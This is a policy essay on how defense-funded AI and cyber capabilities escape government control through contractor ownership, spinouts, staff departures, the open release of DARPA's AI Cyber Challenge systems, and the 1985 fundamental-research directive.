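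The new law expands the checks on foreign ties. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires agencies to examine a firm's foreign owners and debts, its employees, its patents and its cybersecurity, and to look for investors, joint ventures and technology licenses in countries of concern, such as China. An agency must reject a firm if it finds a security risk connecting the firm to anyone on any of eight government lists, including the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. It must also reject a firm if the main source for a security risk is classified, or if it judges that another risk warrants denial. A rejected firm can apply again in a later round.

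The review of technology licenses comes close to a check on customers, since it could reveal that a startup had already licensed its drone model to a Chinese company. But agencies enforce it mainly by withholding money. If the startup signs the license after its last award, an agency can refuse to fund it again and in some cases may be able to demand repayment, but neither step would recover the model's weights.

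The law also creates larger awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award. The firm must match the award with new private investment or government funds from outside the program's first two phases. For a defense award, at least 20 percent of the match must be new Defense Department money, and a senior acquisition official must commit to including the technology in the department's budget plans. A firm could raise the rest from private investors, who will probably want it to find commercial customers as well.

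### The argument over contractor ownership

The main argument for letting contractors own their software is that many AI companies would otherwise avoid defense work. GAO lists intellectual property concerns, slow awards, and special accounting requirements among the reasons some companies find the Defense Department an unattractive customer. A company that sells the same base model to thousands of customers has a lot to lose if a small defense contract gives the government broad rights in it.

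Andrew Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms for a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). The leaders generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contract law and procurement practices, which Bowne considers among the most significant obstacles to working with it. The firms preferred flexible, negotiable agreements. That preference is a good reason to avoid rigid ownership demands, but it is weaker evidence against banning sales to a short list of buyers, because a company could still sell to almost everyone else.

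One argument against contractor ownership is that it makes the government dependent on the vendor. If the Army has only restricted rights in the training code, it cannot hire a rival to retrain the drone model for a new camera. It has to pay the original company, buy more rights or start again. The rules suggest reverse engineering as one alternative to buying more rights in technical data, but reverse engineering a model is a poor substitute for having the code and data used to build it.

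The government also loses leverage over time. Ten of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to move from other transactions to standard contracts for production. By that stage, the company that built the prototype may be the only one that can supply the product. If an official discovers that the Army needs more rights, that need alone is not grounds to challenge the company's restrictions, and the company does not have to sell the rights.

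Broader government rights would reduce this dependence, but they would not stop a dangerous sale, because the company would still have its own copy and the right to sell it. The Army would need a separate promise from the company not to sell to certain buyers. That promise may be hard to get under a standard contract, because officials generally cannot make winning depend on a bidder giving up more rights in its software than the standard license requires. An other transaction agreement gives the Army more room to negotiate, and the Army has the most leverage before it signs, while the company still wants the contract.

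## Spinout companies and the people who leave

A contract binds the company that signs it, but the people who did the work can resign and start their own company or join a competitor. Some leave with a license and a copy of the code, and others take only what they have learned. Research and contests that DARPA paid for have helped Apple, Google and a maker of military drone software in these ways.

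### Siri

In 2003 DARPA began paying researchers to build software that could help with office work and improve with experience. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led CALO, the largest project in the program. The work took five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. To show DARPA that the software was learning, the team compared its performance with what it would have achieved without learning, according to Bonvillian and colleagues.

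The team spent the last phase of the project moving its results into use. Part of CALO went into Command Post of the Future, a military command system whose main contractor was General Dynamics. The team also built a version for DARPA's program managers, but it never passed the certification it needed to run on the agency's computers.

SRI also had a consumer product in mind. Its commercialization board considers whether an idea should be licensed or turned into a new company, and whether SRI has the right patents, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). The board liked the idea of a mobile assistant and recommended Dag Kittlaus, one of the entrepreneurs SRI kept on hand to lead its spinouts, to run the company. According to SRI's *Siri*, SRI spun off the company in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and Siri became an iPhone feature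 in October 2011. Investors had put in $24 million before the sale, and Apple reportedly paid between $150 million and $250 million.

Apple acquired a team and a license. Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures, said the license covered only a small part of the intellectual property from CALO, and he was already planning another company based on the project. The universities that took part also kept their own expertise. Carnegie Mellon University says some of the ideas behind Siri came from its researchers.

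DARPA's usual license and march-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act would not have let it choose Apple's customers or keep the team from leaving. DARPA had little reason to want those powers over a voice assistant, but it would also have lacked them if the product had been dangerous.

Winarsky defended the sale by telling Xconomy that the government might otherwise have had to pay billions of dollars to keep improving the technology. He said consumers were now paying for that work and the market was making the technology available to everybody. The argument about cost is convincing, because Apple has paid for Siri's development ever since. But Apple also decided who could use Siri, and when it launched the new iPhone, it removed the separate app that owners of older phones had been using.

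The founders left Apple too. Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer, who had worked on CALO at SRI, started another assistant company, Viv Labs, which Samsung bought in 2016. The purchase gave a South Korean company experience that DARPA had helped pay for, and Samsung needed no license from DARPA or Apple for what the founders had learned.

### The Grand Challenges

Google's self-driving car project also has roots in a DARPA program, but Google started it mainly by hiring people who had taken part. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a desert course of about 142 miles. No vehicle got further than about seven and a half miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Two years later, a Carnegie Mellon team with Chris Urmson as technical leader won a DARPA race through mock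 city streets with traffic.

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Thrun. It hired Urmson, Mike Montemerlo from the Stanford team and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. The project became Waymo, which now sells rides in driverless cars.

The races showed employers who could make a vehicle work outside a laboratory. Rivals could learn from the teams' published papers, but a paper rarely explains every failed approach. Google could learn about the others by hiring people who remembered them.

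A prize does not by itself give the sponsor any rights in the winner's code. DARPA also gave some teams development money for the 2007 race, and funding agreements can include rights for the government. But winning a prize for driving across a desert does not oblige anyone to work on military vehicles or avoid particular employers. DARPA can set conditions in a competition's rules, as it later did in the AI Cyber Challenge, which required finalists to release their software.

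The military benefited more slowly than Google did. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the armed forces missed it by a wide margin. By then Google's cars had been driving on public roads for years, with people on board who could take over.

### The air-combat program

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat those of the other contractors, including Lockheed Martin, and then defeated a US Air Force pilot 5-0. The simulation gave the programs exact information about the opponent's position, which an aircraft would not have in a real fight. Heron received no cash award for winning, according to Janes, but it became an attractive company to buy.

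Shield AI, a drone and software company in San Diego, bought Heron in July 2021. Edwards (2021) reported that the price was undisclosed and that Heron became a wholly owned division. Shield AI gained engineers with experience in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error, and presumably also the code and rights that Heron owned.

*Shield AI buys Heron Systems* (Liang, 2021) noted that Shield AI already had its own autonomy software, Hivemind. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Heron's DARPA-funded work is in the Hivemind products that Shield AI sells today.

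The combined company now sells to several governments and foreign manufacturers. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum with ST Engineering of Singapore to put Hivemind on that company's platforms. *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) also reported that Shield AI's V-BAT drone had made about 200 flights in Ukraine and that a Ukrainian partner was helping to put Hivemind on strike drones. By the company's count, the V-BAT identified more than 200 Russian targets in 2025.

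On June 17, 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced a US Air Force production contract for software to fly drones alongside crewed fighters. The same day, it signed a partnership with a Spanish maker of drone guidance systems, according to sUAS News' *Shield AI and UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía partner to expand Hivemind autonomy* (2026). Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, told Aviation Week that munitions using Hivemind, the company's autonomy software, hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts.

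In October 2026 the Italian defense company Leonardo agreed to use Shield AI's Hivemind development kit to write new mission software for Proteus, an uncrewed helicopter it is testing for the Royal Navy. Leonardo's engineers will write the software and the company will own it, according to *Leonardo Bought the Autonomy, Not the Autopilot* (2026), from the investment site Nexithon Technologies. The article counts four large contractors that have signed similar deals in under two years, all on undisclosed terms. A development kit spreads more know-how than a finished autopilot because the customer's engineers learn to build autonomy software themselves. If Shield AI ended the license, Leonardo would still own its code, but the code might not run without Hivemind.

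DARPA has no general right to approve these sales just because it ran the contest. The US government's main power over them comes from export controls, which let officials refuse a license or attach conditions before a controlled product leaves the country, whoever paid for its development. Shield AI has to comply with these controls, and its job notice for an *Associate Export & Compliance Analyst* lists offices in Abu Dhabi, Kyiv and Melbourne.

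### In-Q-Tel

The government can also buy part of a company. The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a nonprofit that invests in startups whose products intelligence agencies might need. In-Q-Tel typically combines a small investment with a contract to adapt the product for those agencies. The startup keeps its technology and can sell it to other customers, whose purchases help pay for improvements.

In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, which made software for exploring satellite images on a three-dimensional globe. Google bought Keyhole the next year and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares in the deal and sold them in 2005 for about $2.2 million.

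Shareholders can often get information about a company's finances and owners, so an investment can help the government find out who holds a capability. But a small shareholder normally cannot veto the company's choice of customers, and In-Q-Tel had no stake in Keyhole once Google owned it. In January 2007 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that British troops in Basra had found printed Google Earth images of their bases in insurgents' homes. Google reportedly replaced the images with older ones, but only Google could make that change, and it could not recall the printouts.

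In-Q-Tel was only partly responsible for this danger. Its investment helped to build a convenient way to view the images, but Google bought the images themselves from commercial suppliers. In-Q-Tel was also an early investor in Palantir, now a major supplier of data analysis software to the US military.

### Know-how and the Uber hiring

Know-how can spread without a license or sale. In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber to develop self-driving technology. Uber's staff were to work with researchers at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which did much of its work under contracts with the Defense Department and other outside funders. Within months, Uber had hired about 40 of the center's people.

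Reports differ on the jobs held by the people who left the Carnegie Mellon center for Uber. Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, counted six principal investigators, who lead research projects, and 34 engineers. *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, counted four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians. The center had about 150 researchers before the hiring, according to Popular Science's *Uber Powerful*, and its director, Tony Stentz, was among those who left. A former student of Stentz told the magazine that Uber had gone to "the one place, outside Google, that has all of the right people".

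Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, expected the center's research contracts to fall by about a third, from an average of $25 million to $27 million a year to between $17 million and $18 million in the fiscal year after the departures, Government Technology reported. Moore said the center had not abandoned any research, but Slashdot's summary of the Journal's reporting, *Carnegie Mellon Struggles After Uber Poaches Top Robotics Researchers*, stated that some contracts disappeared when the researchers left. Both accounts could be true if other staff continued the research after those contracts ended.

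The center's defense work recovered at least partly. About a year after the departures, the center had won four new federal contracts worth $11 million over three years, and three of them were for defense. Uber also gave the university $5.5 million for a robotics professorship and three fellowships (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon*). That was less than the center's expected loss of contract income in one year. More than a year after announcing the partnership, Uber and the university had not worked together on any project.

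The agencies that funded the center's research could do little about the hiring. Federal funders often choose a project partly for its lead scientist, and they can require approval for a replacement or end the award. The Tribune-Review reported that the university could lose millions in federal research money because scientists chosen for the funding had left. Ending an award protects the agency's budget, but the agency loses the research and does not get the scientist back.

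A company has stronger remedies when an employee takes files. In 2016 Levandowski left Google and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought. Waymo sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of taking about 14,000 confidential files, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump later pardoned him. Waymo could seek to recover its files and stop Uber from using its secrets, but it had no claim to the general experience its former engineers had gained.

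### Intelligence skills for sale

Governments try much harder to control people who have worked in intelligence. The best-documented cases concern hacking rather than AI, but they test the personnel controls a government might use for defense AI researchers.

More than a dozen former US intelligence operatives worked for the United Arab Emirates on a surveillance operation called Project Raven, according to a Reuters investigation published in January 2019. At first they worked through CyberPoint, an American contractor with a US government license to help the Emirates. In 2016 the operation moved to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and some of the Americans went with it. Project Raven spied on journalists and dissidents, and its targets included Americans.

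US law can treat skilled help to a foreign military or intelligence service as an export, even if nobody sends a file. Prosecutors used this rule against three former operatives who had continued the work at DarkMatter without a license. In September 2021, the three agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million and accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances to avoid prosecution. The agreement came more than five years after they moved to DarkMatter, and the Emirates had already used their skills by then.

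The sale of hacking tools from Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, was a more direct betrayal. Trenchant makes exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into devices. Peter Williams, a manager there, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025). He stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

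Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022. In October 2024, the FBI alerted Trenchant that some of the company's code had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant made Williams general manager that month, and Williams oversaw the company's internal investigation, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The company fired another employee, who denied taking anything. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams agreed to sell the broker another tool for $500,000.

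Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in February 2026. Zero Day reported that a court later ordered $10 million in restitution, although prosecutors had sought $35 million. On the day he was sentenced, the United States imposed sanctions on the broker, using a law against intellectual property theft for the first time, according to Baker McKenzie. These penalties may deter others, but they could not take back the tools. 404 Media's *Government Hacking Tools Are Now in Criminals' Hands (with Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai)* describes evidence that the tools reached the Russian government and possibly Chinese criminals.

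Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission. The Justice Department said the tools were meant only for the US government and select allies. Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, so the government relied on Trenchant's ownership to punish a transfer that threatened national security.

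In 2018 Israeli prosecutors accused a former employee of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, of stealing its code and trying to sell it for $50 million. The person approached as a buyer told NSO, and police made an arrest within weeks. The theft at Trenchant took much longer to come to light because the company's manager had found a willing buyer.

Israel's main signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, trains many conscripts who leave the army in their early twenties. Its veterans have founded or staffed a large part of the country's technology industry. Gil Shwed, for example, served in the unit before co-founding Check Point, which sells network security to companies around the world.

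Other veterans went into spyware. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of the unit, co-founded Paragon, whose spyware can read messages on a phone. An American investment firm agreed to buy the company in December 2024. The next month, WhatsApp said attackers had used Paragon's product against about 90 people, including journalists.

Israel requires export licenses for spyware, but these do not cover everything the spyware's makers know. In March 2019 the *New York Times* reported that DarkMatter, which ran the later stage of Project Raven, had hired Unit 8200 veterans, including some from NSO, to work in Cyprus. They could build new tools there without exporting NSO's software from Israel.

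### What the safeguards catch

Post-employment bans work best soon after someone leaves. After Project Raven, Congress barred people who had held certain intelligence positions from doing security work for foreign governments for at least 30 months after leaving, unless they got a waiver. The ban could keep a recruiter from hiring a team straight out of an agency, but it would not have stopped Williams, who was working for a US contractor and had left Australian intelligence years before the first sale.

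Most other US post-employment rules are meant to prevent corruption. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a contract the official personally handled, and some officials must wait a year before taking pay from a large contractor they dealt with. These rules generally do not stop a researcher from using experience gained at a defense agency to build a commercial product.

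The government can learn where people have gone through reporting duties, but only if they report honestly. Retired members of the US armed forces need permission to work for foreign governments. In 2022 the *Washington Post* found that the authorities had approved about 95 percent of more than 500 requests since 2015. Such a system gives officials a record and a chance to object, but it seldom stops anyone. It also misses people who hide their work, such as Williams, who used a false name with the broker.

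Lifelong secrecy agreements cover information for as long as it remains classified, and the government can enforce them strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without the required review, although the government had not claimed in the case that the book contained secrets. But the agreements work better against an author than against someone who sells secrets privately, because the government can see a published book.

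Prosecution has the clearest record, but it came late in both American cases. It also requires a specific offense, such as taking a file or helping a foreign service without a license. The known cases cannot show how many people broke the rules unnoticed, or how many followed them because they feared prosecution.

Suppose an engineer who trained the Army's drone model joins a foreign drone maker. A secrecy agreement can bar the engineer from disclosing which vehicles the Army most wanted to find, and the former employer can sue if the engineer takes its training code. If the new job involves weapons, the engineer may also need an export license. But if the job is to build software that counts trucks for a port, the engineer can probably use everything learned about choosing footage, spotting bad labels and avoiding failed methods. The foreign company can later use that knowledge in a military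 project, and the US government may never find out.

### Experts who move into government

A government that made it very hard to leave defense research would also have trouble recruiting. DARPA depends on program managers who come from universities and companies, usually for three to five years. Bonvillian and colleagues describe how Benjamin Mann, a mathematician at the National Science Foundation, moved to DARPA in 2004 to run a program on finding patterns in large data sets. The program paid for research by Gunnar Carlsson at Stanford, who co-founded a company, Ayasdi, based on that research. When Mann left DARPA in 2010, Ayasdi made him a vice president.

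The government gained from Mann's knowledge of the field, and Ayasdi from Mann's knowledge of the program. A long ban on such jobs might have kept Mann from joining DARPA as well as Ayasdi.

Reserve schemes let people serve without giving up their civilian careers. In June 2025 the US Army made four current or former executives of technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Such officers can help the Army judge suppliers' offers and decide which rights to ask for in a contract. Israel also calls Unit 8200 veterans back for reserve duty, so the unit can use skills they gained in companies.

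People who work for both government and industry can also shape the rules in their employers' favor. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) finds that industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. An executive who advises the Army on software contracts may know better than any career official which restrictions would work, but may also have the most to lose from them.

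## The AI Cyber Challenge and the decision to release its tools

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 for cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help. These systems are dual-use because an attacker can exploit the same flaws that a defender would repair. DARPA nevertheless required the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. Siri and Heron's air-combat software reached new owners because companies bought and sold them, but in this contest the government itself chose to spread a capability and deliberately gave up most of its control over it.

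DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. In it, automated systems attacked and defended simplified programs in a controlled testbed, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report by the team that later won the AI Cyber Challenge. ForAllSecure, a startup founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, won the earlier contest with a system called Mayhem. The company kept the code and sold Mayhem commercially, including to the Defense Department. Another finalist, Shellphish, chose to publish its system.

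### A contest that paid for repairs

The new contest used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on it, and volunteers maintain much of it. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that took part.

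The final in August 2025 lasted about 143 hours, and the rules prohibited any human intervention. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in code taken from real projects. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of several finalist teams and the contest's organizers, describes the scoring. A team earned one or two points for proving that a flaw existed and three to six for a working patch, or repair to the code. Faster answers earned more. A team could lose up to seven points for a report that matched a proof with the wrong patch. The organizers set these values according to how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

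The organizers also corrected a mistake from the semifinal, when a team could get credit for a patch only if that team had proved the flaw existed. In the final, they tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a team that was better at fixing flaws than finding them could still score.

Commercial laboratories supplied the AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Each team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing during the scored round. About 94 percent of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The teams had mostly built software that directs these models and checks their work, so they had none of the laboratories' model weights to publish.

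### What the release rule gave away

The rules required any competitor that accepted prize money to release its software as open source, as a project manager explained on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). DARPA needed the rule because the prizes alone, which totaled more than $29 million across the contest, gave it no rights in the code.

DARPA first planned to fund some small firms through SBIR, but in December 2023 it replaced that plan with prizes of $1 million each for up to seven small businesses (DARPA, 2023). The change may have made it easier to require firms to publish their software, because a prize does not come with SBIR's 20-year protection for that software.

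Each finalist had to use a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that accepts only licenses allowing anyone to use the software for any purpose. DARPA therefore gave up all four powers of control over the published code. It cannot know who has downloaded the code, forbid its use in attacks, stop people from passing it on, or delete their copies.

However, the teams agreed to release only what DARPA called their "competition" systems, and they could keep later improvements to themselves. Anyone who runs a published system with a commercial model also needs an account with the model's provider, which can set conditions and close the account. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore hold some of the control that DARPA gave away, but they lose it when a user switches to a model that runs on the user's own computers.

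The organizers released the tools but limited disclosure of the real flaws the tools found during the final. They reported each flaw privately to the affected project and withheld the details from the public until the project released a fix or a standard 90-day period ended. This was probably the more important restriction, because an unrepaired flaw in a widely used program is more immediately useful to an attacker than a tool that might find one.

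Four of the seven teams published their systems on August 8, 2025, when DARPA announced the winners, and the others followed. Some of the capability was already outside the United States. The winner, Team Atlanta, included Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Theori, which placed third, works in both the United States and South Korea.

### What the systems could do

The finalists' combined results improved greatly in a year:

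| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found by at least one team | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched by at least one team | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

Teams patched 68 percent of all 63 flaws and about 80 percent of the flaws they found. DARPA incorrectly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found.

No single system did this well. Trail of Bits came second, with 28 flaws found and 19 patched. Zhang and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 valid proofs and 31 correct patches. Much of the gap between them came from differences in reliability. The second- and third-place systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

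Zhang and colleagues tried existing tools on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions to see how hard the test was. A standard automated testing method found 34 of them, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, correctly patched 33. The researchers concluded that a system applying such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Attackers and defenders could therefore already do about half of what the contest demanded, although combining discovery and repair without human involvement took the finalists' engineering.

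The argument for releasing the tools depends on their patches, many of which were wrong. Between 16 and 21 percent of the patches submitted by the top two teams were wrong, as were more than two-thirds of those from two other finalists. In the laboratory tests, experts found that 38 percent of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a later review of 630 AI-generated patches found the same problem in 20 to 40 percent of them.

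The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the nonprofit that coordinated the checking, reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which did not count as security problems under the affected projects' policies.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The announcement does not define a task, and the comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,000 in the final, or roughly $960 per team for each of the 53 projects they analyzed. The same total comes to more than $8,000 for each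 of the 43 patched flaws, although the teams were duplicating one another's work. None of these figures includes the two years of development.

### From published code to working tools

Outsiders could do little with the published code at first. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than six months after the final and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines.

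The researchers, who included members of Team Atlanta, built a shared framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems on a single computer and lets users combine parts from different teams. Moving three parts of Team Atlanta's system to the framework took between one and just over four working days each. With a model budget of $50 per project, the researchers found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. By the time OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS in April 2026, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects.

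The code therefore needed its authors' know-how before it became useful to many other people. That know-how is also moving into industry. Chin and nine colleagues wrote the OSS-CRS paper, and a conference program from August 2026 lists four of the ten as working at Microsoft.

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per finalist, for teams that used their systems after the contest to find and fix flaws in important software. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had paid out $830,000. Some teams have continued since. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and the projects have patched 36 of them, according to Woeste.

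The two companies among the top three chose different business models. Theori sells a system called Xint and has contracts to evaluate businesses' products. The release rule did not prevent this, because a company can publish one version and sell a better one, or sell its engineers' time. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software and has not turned its system, Buttercup, into a commercial product. Its research director, Trent Brunson, told Cybersecurity Dive that doing so would "fundamentally" change the company.

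Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to reach, have been slow to use the tools. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said that some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success in a project with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. But it had to build an entirely new system, because device makers typically supply their software in a form that is hard for AI models to read.

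### Who gains from the release

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, justified the release by saying that current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. The shortage is worst among defenders, because a criminal group can concentrate its money on one target, while thousands of open-source projects each need protection and often have no security budget. These projects could not all have bought a commercial product, and DARPA could not easily have chosen which of them deserved a license.

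Repairs to open-source software also help people who never use the tools. A company that makes hospital equipment may ignore cyber reasoning systems, but its next update can include a library that one of the teams has fixed. This is the best evidence so far for DARPA's decision, because it makes infrastructure operators' slow adoption of the tools less damaging.

The code is free, but running it costs money. The finalists spent between $7,800 and $103,300 each in the final alone. Brunson said that companies might spend $50,000 or more on commercial models without realizing it, and presented the contest's tools as a cheaper alternative. But Brunson's company built one of those tools, and their users also have to pay for a model unless they run one locally.

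Defenders also have to spend time on every report. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program and one of the contest's targets, ended their bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed them. According to OpenSSF's podcast, some maintainers thought it too aggressive for contest teams to introduce themselves by submitting a patch. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a separate pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If people have to do that much checking, a free tool will help a project only when somebody also pays for their time.

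One objection to open release is that attackers receive the same code. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that these tools offer "a potential advantage for attackers" who get access to the same data. Chin and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that their framework favors defenders because it produces tested patches as well as proofs of flaws. That argument is only partly convincing, because users can skip the repair stage. Four of the first five tools the researchers connected to OSS-CRS only find flaws.

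Repair also takes longer than discovery, because a patch has to be correct, the maintainers have to accept it, and users have to install it. An attacker can exploit a flaw without any of these steps. When Chin and colleagues wrote up their ten flaws, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six. The researchers had reported all ten privately, but an attacker with the same tool could have found them too and exploited them until users installed the fixes.

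DARPA cannot undo the release if it proves to be a mistake. It could take down the public archive, but copies would remain, and anyone could keep improving them. In 2026, Anthropic instead restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so the company can still change who may use it.

The release probably made little difference to the most capable attackers. A well-funded intelligence service could have built a similar system, and could have adapted the published code long before OSS-CRS made that easy. Better models have since reduced the value of the 2025 code to everyone. The attackers who gained most probably had some skill and little money, like the defenders DARPA wanted to help.

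DARPA could have given the code to maintainers and infrastructure operators first and published it later. Outsiders could hardly use the systems in the first six months, so a six-month delay would have done defenders little harm, though it might have postponed the open collaboration that made the tools usable. But a delay would have achieved little unless defenders had used the time to repair software, and their slow uptake suggests that many would not have.

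### Evidence of misuse

Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could adapt the released systems for attacks, use the study itself as a guide to building offensive tools, or exploit the contest's data on real flaws before users have installed the repairs. They do not report that any of this has happened. Cybersecurity Dive and Woeste do not describe any attacks with the released tools either, but both articles are about what defenders have achieved, and neither describes a search for misuse. The lack of reported attacks is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

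Good evidence would connect a particular attack to the released code. Investigators might find a copy of one of the systems on an attacker's server, along with records showing that it found the flaw used in the attack. A court case could produce messages in which the attackers discuss the tool. A model provider might also recognize a released system from the requests it sends and link the account to a known group, but only while attackers use commercial models.

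Other signs would be harder to interpret. If attackers exploit a flaw that one of the systems can find, a person or another AI tool could also have found it. Download counts do not distinguish attackers from students and defenders. An increase in attacks since August 2025 could also be due to commercial models, which improved rapidly over the same period. To attribute part of the increase to DARPA's decision, researchers would need to show that attacks rose more for the kinds of software and flaws the released systems handle well than for those they handle badly.

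## Open publication

DARPA needed a special rule to make the contest's finalists publish their code. Basic research rarely needs one, because professors publish their results anyway, and US policy leaves them free to do so even when a defense agency funds the work. Publication makes the ideas available to everyone, and in AI it often releases the code, data and model weights too. The agency can restrict almost none of this afterward, so its main chance to keep control is before the research starts.

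### Classify it or leave it alone

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was building its military with American technology, and some wanted to restrict unclassified research at universities. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

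Three years later, President Reagan settled the question with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Its main rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research. The agency must consider classification before it awards the money and must review its grants and contracts periodically.

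An Army grant to study why image-recognition programs fail in haze would normally count as fundamental research, but a contract to install such a program on a particular drone would not, because that is development. Whether a project between these cases qualifies depends on whether scientists usually publish that kind of work, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. Computer scientists routinely publish methods for tracking a person from one camera to another, so a university project on that subject would probably qualify.

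The rule gives researchers some certainty. A professor can promise doctoral students that they will be able to publish their theses, and a program manager cannot quietly ask for unclassified results to stay private. But it leaves the agency with no option short of classification for research that is merely worrying. Classifying a project excludes everyone without a security clearance, including most students, so an agency has good reason not to classify work that may turn out to be harmless, and the results may be published before any danger is obvious.

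Scientists who had fought for the policy were pleased. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a comment in *Physics Today*, called NSDD-189 a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions that come from "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can add its own. Export control law is one source of these restrictions, although it exempts most published work. Some cryptographers had also agreed to let the National Security Agency see their papers before publication, but the directive did not extend that practice to other fields.

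The policy has outlasted the Soviet Union. In 2026 the Defense Department still defined fundamental research by reference to the 1985 directive.

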